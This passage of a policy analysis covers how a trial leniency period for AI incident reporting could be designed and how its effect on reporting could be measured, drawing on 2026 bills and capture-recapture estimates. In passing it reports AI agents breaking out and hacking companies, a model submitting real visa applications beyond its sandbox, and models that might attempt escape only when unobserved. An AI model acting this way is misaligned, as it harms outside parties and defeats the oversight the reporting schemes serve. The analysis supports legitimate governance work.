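Critics can question the task force's premise that the old security standards are outdated. McKinney and Python (2026) argue that AI's involvement makes the recent breaches feel like a new problem, although good security practices have long existed. The digital rights group EFF published their paper, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, four days after the meeting, but it wasn't a reply to the task force. Still, if ordinary precautions would have prevented a breach, forgiving the company that neglected them rewards carelessness.

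Critics have a stronger argument about developers, given the record of 2026. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack someone. The federal anti-hacking law requires proof that the attacker intended to gain access without permission, which is hard to establish when an AI system acted by itself. Developers therefore already had little to fear from federal law when they reported slowly or waited for outsiders to find the incidents. A formal promise of leniency seems unlikely to make them report much faster.

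Supporters could reply that companies fear uncertainty as much as penalties. No court has settled who is responsible for an agent's actions, and a company's lawyers may not want its disclosures to become evidence in the first case. The threats from the task force and the Federal Trade Commission probably added to that worry. Yet OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in the week after the task force's warning. Public scrutiny was intense by then, so this doesn't prove that threats work, but it is some evidence against the idea that threats stop companies from disclosing incidents.

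The proposal also needs to define "voluntary". Google made its disclosure after a journalist had called. If that counts as voluntary, a company could keep quiet until someone finds out and still claim the relief. The FAA's disclosure programme for airlines avoids this by requiring them to report a violation before the agency learns of it.

### Which penalty it would waive, and whom it would bind

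As described, the advice would limit how agencies penalize a company for a breach, and it has no obvious bearing on fines for late or false reports. AI developers face hardly any federal penalties for failing to report a breakout, because they have no clear federal duty to report one. Operators of critical infrastructure already have federal reporting duties, so for them "regulatory flexibility" could also mean leniency towards late or incomplete reports. Agencies would need to specify whether it does.

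October's warning and November's advice therefore conflict less than they seem to. The warning threatened companies that delay a report, while the advice offered relief from the consequences of the incident itself. Combining them would come close to the view that a regulator should protect honest reports and punish concealment. However, there is no legal duty to report, and without one the threat cannot be enforced. The national standards that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, discussed in November might eventually create that duty, but only if they become binding.

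Suppose a Californian developer's AI agent breaks into companies in Texas, Belgium and Australia in March 2027, and the developer voluntarily reports this to a federal agency. The table shows who could still act against the developer.

| Who could act | Possible grounds | Would the November advice stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Product safety | Only if the commission follows it |
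| Justice Department | Anti-hacking law | Unclear, as the advice concerns regulatory liability |
| California's attorney general | Failing to report under SB 53, or breaking the company's own framework | No |
| New York and Illinois | Their own reporting laws | No |
| EU's AI Office | The AI Act | No |
| Australian authorities | Australian law | No |
| The companies whose systems the agent entered | Negligence or similar claims | No |

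The advice doesn't bind even the federal agencies, which can ignore it or stop following it after a few months. The developer also has to consider whether its report could reach the others on the list. Unless a law keeps the report confidential and bars its use in court, the Belgian company's lawyers could ask for it.

The gap between federal and state policy may be especially awkward. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS notes, but state laws still apply. From January, a developer that discovers a reportable incident could have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, and could face penalties for not reporting it, even if the federal government offers leniency.

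Companies also can't easily judge what the relief is worth, because they don't know which federal rules apply to them. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the government planned to publish an overview in November of the laws and regulations covering American AI labs, according to Newsroom America. Such an overview would at least show which penalties agencies have to waive.

Only Congress could protect a company from states and private lawsuits as well as from federal agencies, and even Congress couldn't bind the EU or Australia. It created a similar protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December. The Act shields companies from liability for some defensive monitoring that could otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, and Reuters reports that the industry regards it as central to its collective defence. In testimony to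 two House subcommittees, published by the Institute for Security and Technology as *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), Nick Leiserson urged Congress to take the lead on AI-enabled cyber risk.

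## How the terms of a trial period could be set and its effects measured

The White House advice doesn't specify which penalties agencies would waive, for which companies or until when. A legislature setting up a trial period would have to decide all three, and it could borrow clauses from two bills introduced in Congress in 2026. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Neither is law. Trahan has since revised the *FRONTIER Act*, so the details below come from its July text. The sponsors wrote these clauses as permanent rules, but most would also work in a trial.

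### Which penalty to waive

A law can forgive the event, forgive mistakes in the report, or forgive neither but stop anyone from using the report as evidence.

Moran's bill would limit how reports can be used. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information in it to regulate that developer or take enforcement action. There are three exceptions: agencies could use the report to deal with a danger to the public, the Commerce Department could use it to enforce the reporting duty, and the developer would remain liable for the event if someone proved the case with information obtained independently.

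Under Moran's bill, a developer would have seven days to report an incident and could be fined up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence. A developer that reported three weeks after learning of an incident would be 14 days late and could owe $28 million. In the earlier example, a developer facing $50 million in costs from publicity and lawsuits found reporting worthwhile only when the fine reached $75 million. The maximum fine under the bill would exceed that amount once the report was 38 days late.

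A drawback of the use limit is that lawyers will argue about what "independently" means. If an investigator finds a server log that proves negligence, the developer can claim that she only knew where to look because of its report. A narrower clause avoids some of these disputes. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), a proposal for a permanent panel to investigate major hacks, would have kept the board's own reports out of lawsuits for damages.

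During a trial period, the best penalty to waive is the fine for an honest mistake about what the rule requires. Moran's bill, for example, would make developers report a near miss if serious harm was "reasonably likely" and only luck, not their own safeguards, prevented it. Two careful engineers could easily disagree about whether an incident meets that test. Companies should need this waiver less as they see how the regulator decides real cases. Their fear of lawsuits won't fade that way, so any limit on using their reports against them should be permanent.

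### Who gets the waiver, and for how long

Some companies need a longer trial period than others. The FRONTIER Act would require every developer above 10²⁶ training operations to report incidents and publish model reports. It would add duties for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and further duties above $5 billion and $10 billion. A legislature could give the lowest tier a year without fines for honest mistakes and give the highest tier, which can afford large compliance departments, three months or no trial period.

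The waiver could end on one date for everyone, or run separately for each company from its first filing, as the SEC's limit on liability did. Separate periods are fairer to companies that enter the market later, but they mean that some developer will always be in its trial period, and a company might use a subsidiary to get a second one. The waiver could treat a developer and its affiliates as one company, as the FRONTIER Act does when it measures a developer's size.

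For incidents, the law also has to say what must fall within the trial's dates. If it covered incidents that a developer discovers during the trial and reports on time, the developer would have a reason to search its old logs before the year ends. A developer could lie about when it discovered an incident, but Moran's bill would require the report to state the discovery date, so the lie would be a false statement, which no waiver should cover.

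The trial shouldn't begin until the regulator has published the form. The EU published its form three months late. Both bills allow about 180 days for this kind of preparation. A trial that follows a long preparation period can delay full enforcement a great deal. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider much too slow. A twelve-month waiver after that would delay full penalties for two and a half years.

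### What the law should never waive

Aviation's programmes exclude crimes and deliberate violations, and an AI trial would need similar exclusions. At a minimum, a developer should face full penalties from the first day for hiding an incident it knows it must report, lying in a report, or keeping quiet about an imminent danger.

Under a useful rule in the FRONTIER Act, a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in a model report or "convey a false impression", unless it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. The phrase "false impression" could cover a sentence that is literally true but misleading. The July rule applies only to model reports, so a trial would need the same rule for incident reports.

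The bill gives developers 24 hours to alert law enforcement to imminent danger and 72 hours to report an ordinary incident. The SAFE AI Act draft also treats emergencies separately. Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary could order a halt almost immediately, long before most of the other rules applied.

Investigative powers should also apply throughout the trial period, since a regulator that can't ask questions is unlikely to find concealment. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department demand records and summon witnesses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, objects that the July text gave the government no power to investigate the incidents developers report. The power to demand records is useful only if the records still exist, so GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve.

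### Who may see the reports

A regulator could keep reports to itself, share them with other agencies or publish them. Moran's bill exempts reports from public records requests and allows the Commerce Department to share them with other agencies, including law enforcement. Those agencies would have to observe the same limits on how the reports are used. Without that condition, one agency could penalize a reporter for information that another had promised not to use against it.

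The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive incident reports and sue over violations of the reporting rules. This would make it less likely that one friendly regulator will ignore a bad report, as the FAA's office did with Southwest. Developers would also have many more readers to worry about, so a legislature that chose this option would have a greater need to limit how the reports can be used.

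The same bill would make model reports public. A developer could redact them, but would have to send the government the full text. Anonymised incident totals would go to Congress and the president each year, and the government would publish a list of registered large developers.

### What feedback companies get

A regulator could comment privately on each first filing or, as insurance regulators did, publish common mistakes without naming companies, which costs less.

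For incident reports, the most valuable feedback would be quick answers on what counts as an incident. The FRONTIER Act includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads this as covering every escape from a test environment, but asks the sponsors to define "loss of control". A regulator could publish its answer the first time a developer asked, so that others would not have to argue the same point.

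The regulator could also tie money to its feedback. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers joining a voluntary reporting scheme could pay a bond and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. In a trial, a developer might deposit $20 million and recover $5 million after each satisfactory quarter, so it would still have money at stake while fines were suspended. The regulator would have to define "satisfactory" carefully, because a developer that feared losing its deposit whenever it admitted a failure would again have a reason not to report.

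### What ends the waiver

A fixed end date is the simplest choice, but the FAA's one-year study lasted four years because the agency could extend it. A legislature could keep the power to extend a trial for itself, or allow the regulator to extend it once after publishing an evaluation. It could also require advance notice of any extension. Under the FRONTIER Act, changes to the size thresholds take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to duties that arise later. A similar rule for extensions would stop companies from lobbying for relief in the final week.

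The waiver could end early for a company that hid an incident. The company should lose leniency for later reports, but the limits on how its earlier reports can be used should stay in place. Otherwise, every developer would have to wonder whether its old reports might become evidence.

All this belongs in the law itself. *Congress moves at tech pace* points to the original Cyber Safety Review Board, which existed only under an executive order. The government dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating a major breach of telephone companies.

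### Different terms for incidents and capabilities

Moran's bill uses one reporting channel for incidents and dangerous capabilities. A developer would have seven days to report either that its model had tried to evade oversight or that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The same use limit would apply to both reports. The limit makes sense for an account of a mistake, but regulators need capability reports mainly to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill's exception for dangers to public safety might cover the worst cases, but an agency shouldn't have to prove a danger before it can use a capability report for that purpose.

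The following terms would suit the two kinds of report better.

| Choice | Incident reports | Capability reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fines waived | Honest mistakes about whether or how to report | Honest estimates that turn out to be wrong |
| Length | Twelve months from publication of the form | The first report or two, since companies release models at different times |
| Never waived | Concealment, false statements, silence about imminent danger | Missing reports, false statements, withheld test results |
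| Use limit | Permanent | None on supervision |
| Readers | Regulators; totals for the public | The public, with a full copy for the regulator |
| Feedback | Fast answers on what counts | Comments on methods before the next release |

### Estimating how many incidents companies report

Candour is hard to measure because nobody knows how many incidents there were. Biologists have a similar problem counting fish in a lake, and use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

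Suppose developers report 40 AI incidents in a year, outsiders independently find 20, and ten are on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If that is also true of the incidents outsiders missed, the 40 reports are half of the total:

40 × 20 / 10 = 80.

The two lists together contain 50 different incidents, so about 30 escaped both.

The estimate is imprecise even if the method works perfectly. With only 20 outside discoveries, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which puts the total between roughly 55 and 150.

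A more serious problem is that conspicuous incidents are more likely to be on both lists. When an agent crashes a public website, outsiders can easily notice, and its developer would struggle to deny it. In the table, the true number of incidents is 200, but each list is as long as before.

| | Conspicuous | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 24 | 176 | 200 |
| Reported by developers | 18 | 22 | 40 |
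| Found by outsiders | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| On both lists | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The formula still gives 80, so a regulator would conclude that developers had reported half of their incidents when they had reported a fifth. Calculating each column separately gives the right answers, 18 × 12 / 9 = 24 and 22 × 8 / 1 = 176. But the second figure depends on a single match. Two matches would give 88, and none would give no estimate.

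The lists also have to be independent. In several of the 2026 cases, a company disclosed an incident only after an outsider had found it or started asking. If five of the ten shared incidents came to light that way, they aren't evidence of what the company would have volunteered. Removing them from the developers' list gives an estimated total of 35 × 20 / 5 = 140 incidents and a voluntary reporting rate of 25%. Journalists can also make the estimated total too high if they look only for incidents that companies haven't disclosed, because they will find few matches.

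Even matching the lists requires deciding what counts as one incident. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. It submitted one in May and 19 in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). These could count as one incident, two or 20. An outsider may also see a break-in without knowing whose agent did it, which is one reason to support GovAI's call for more reliable ways of tracing agents.

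The AI Incident Database could supply some of the outside list, once researchers had removed cases that developers announced themselves. Reports from victims would help too. The best source would probably be auditors who read a random sample of each developer's logs, because they could find incidents that no outsider would notice. But nobody can count incidents that the logs don't show. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a model might stop trying to escape, or it might learn to try only when nobody is watching. Either change would lead to fewer reports.

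### Measuring quality and anchoring

The quality of reports is easier to measure. Before reading any reports, researchers could write a checklist of what a good one contains. For an incident, the checklist might include whether the report gives the date of discovery, identifies the safeguard that failed, describes the repair and states what the developer still doesn't know. Two people would score each report separately, without knowing what year it came from, so that they couldn't unconsciously favour later reports. Someone would first have to black out dates and model names, although an expert may still recognise a famous incident.

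The checklist has to stay the same from year to year, with any new questions scored separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) shows that repeated comparison is practical. It compared developers' incident reporting in July 2025, and the institute used the same indicator again that November. However, the indicator mainly covers companies' policies and promises, and a trial would need to score the reports themselves. Researchers would also have to check a sample against internal records, because a report can satisfy every item on the checklist and still be wrong.

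To look for anchoring, they could compare the later filings of companies that took part in a trial with those of companies that faced full penalties from the start. Suppose the trial companies omitted ten checklist items from their first reports and still omitted seven of them two years later, while the other companies began with eight omissions and still had three. The trial companies would have kept 70% of their early gaps and the others 38%, which would be a sign that the trial had set a low standard. It would be weak evidence if companies had chosen whether to take part, because, as with the insurers, volunteers may differ from the rest. Companies outside the trial may also copy what they see in published trial reports, which would hide some of the effect.

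### A staggered start

A regulator could avoid the selection bias of a volunteer trial by randomly choosing how long each developer's penalty waiver lasts. Every developer would have to report from the same day, and hiding an incident would be punishable throughout. Fines for honest mistakes would be waived for six months for half of the developers and for twelve months for the rest, so only the first group would face these fines in months seven to twelve.

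Suppose the average checklist score of the first group rises from 50 in the first half of the year to 65 in the second, while that of the group still protected rises from 52 to 60. Both groups improved, but the first improved by seven points more, which is an estimate of the fines' effect. Looking only at the first group's scores before and after would have meant attributing all 15 points to the fines.

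Companies would object that a lottery treats competitors unequally. The regulator could answer by giving every company six months of leniency, with half the companies receiving it in the first half of the year and the rest in the second. But the later group would face full penalties while learning the rules, when they most need room for mistakes.

The bigger difficulty is that there are so few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and there are only ten ways to choose two of five to lose the waiver early. The clearest evidence that fines work would be both of those companies improving more than the other three, but a lottery would produce that result one time in ten even if fines had no effect. Researchers usually want the odds of such a coincidence to be below one in 20, which this design can't achieve.

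Collecting more reports from each company doesn't solve this, because one company's reports share lawyers, managers and monitoring. A single scandal could also change how all five companies behave. Tossing a coin for each company to decide which half of the year it gets the waiver would give 32 possible arrangements instead of ten, so chance alone would produce a perfect result one time in 32. But the coins could put all five companies in the same group, and what a company learned in the first half of the year would affect its reports in the second.

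Including every developer above the computing threshold would give a larger sample, but would also bring in companies whose models may be less dangerous. If the trial covered only the five largest, a regulator would have to rely more on studying each one closely, comparing its reports with its logs and asking its staff why they disclosed what they did. The regulator should write down beforehand what it would expect to see if the waiver was working, so that nobody can choose a flattering measure afterwards.
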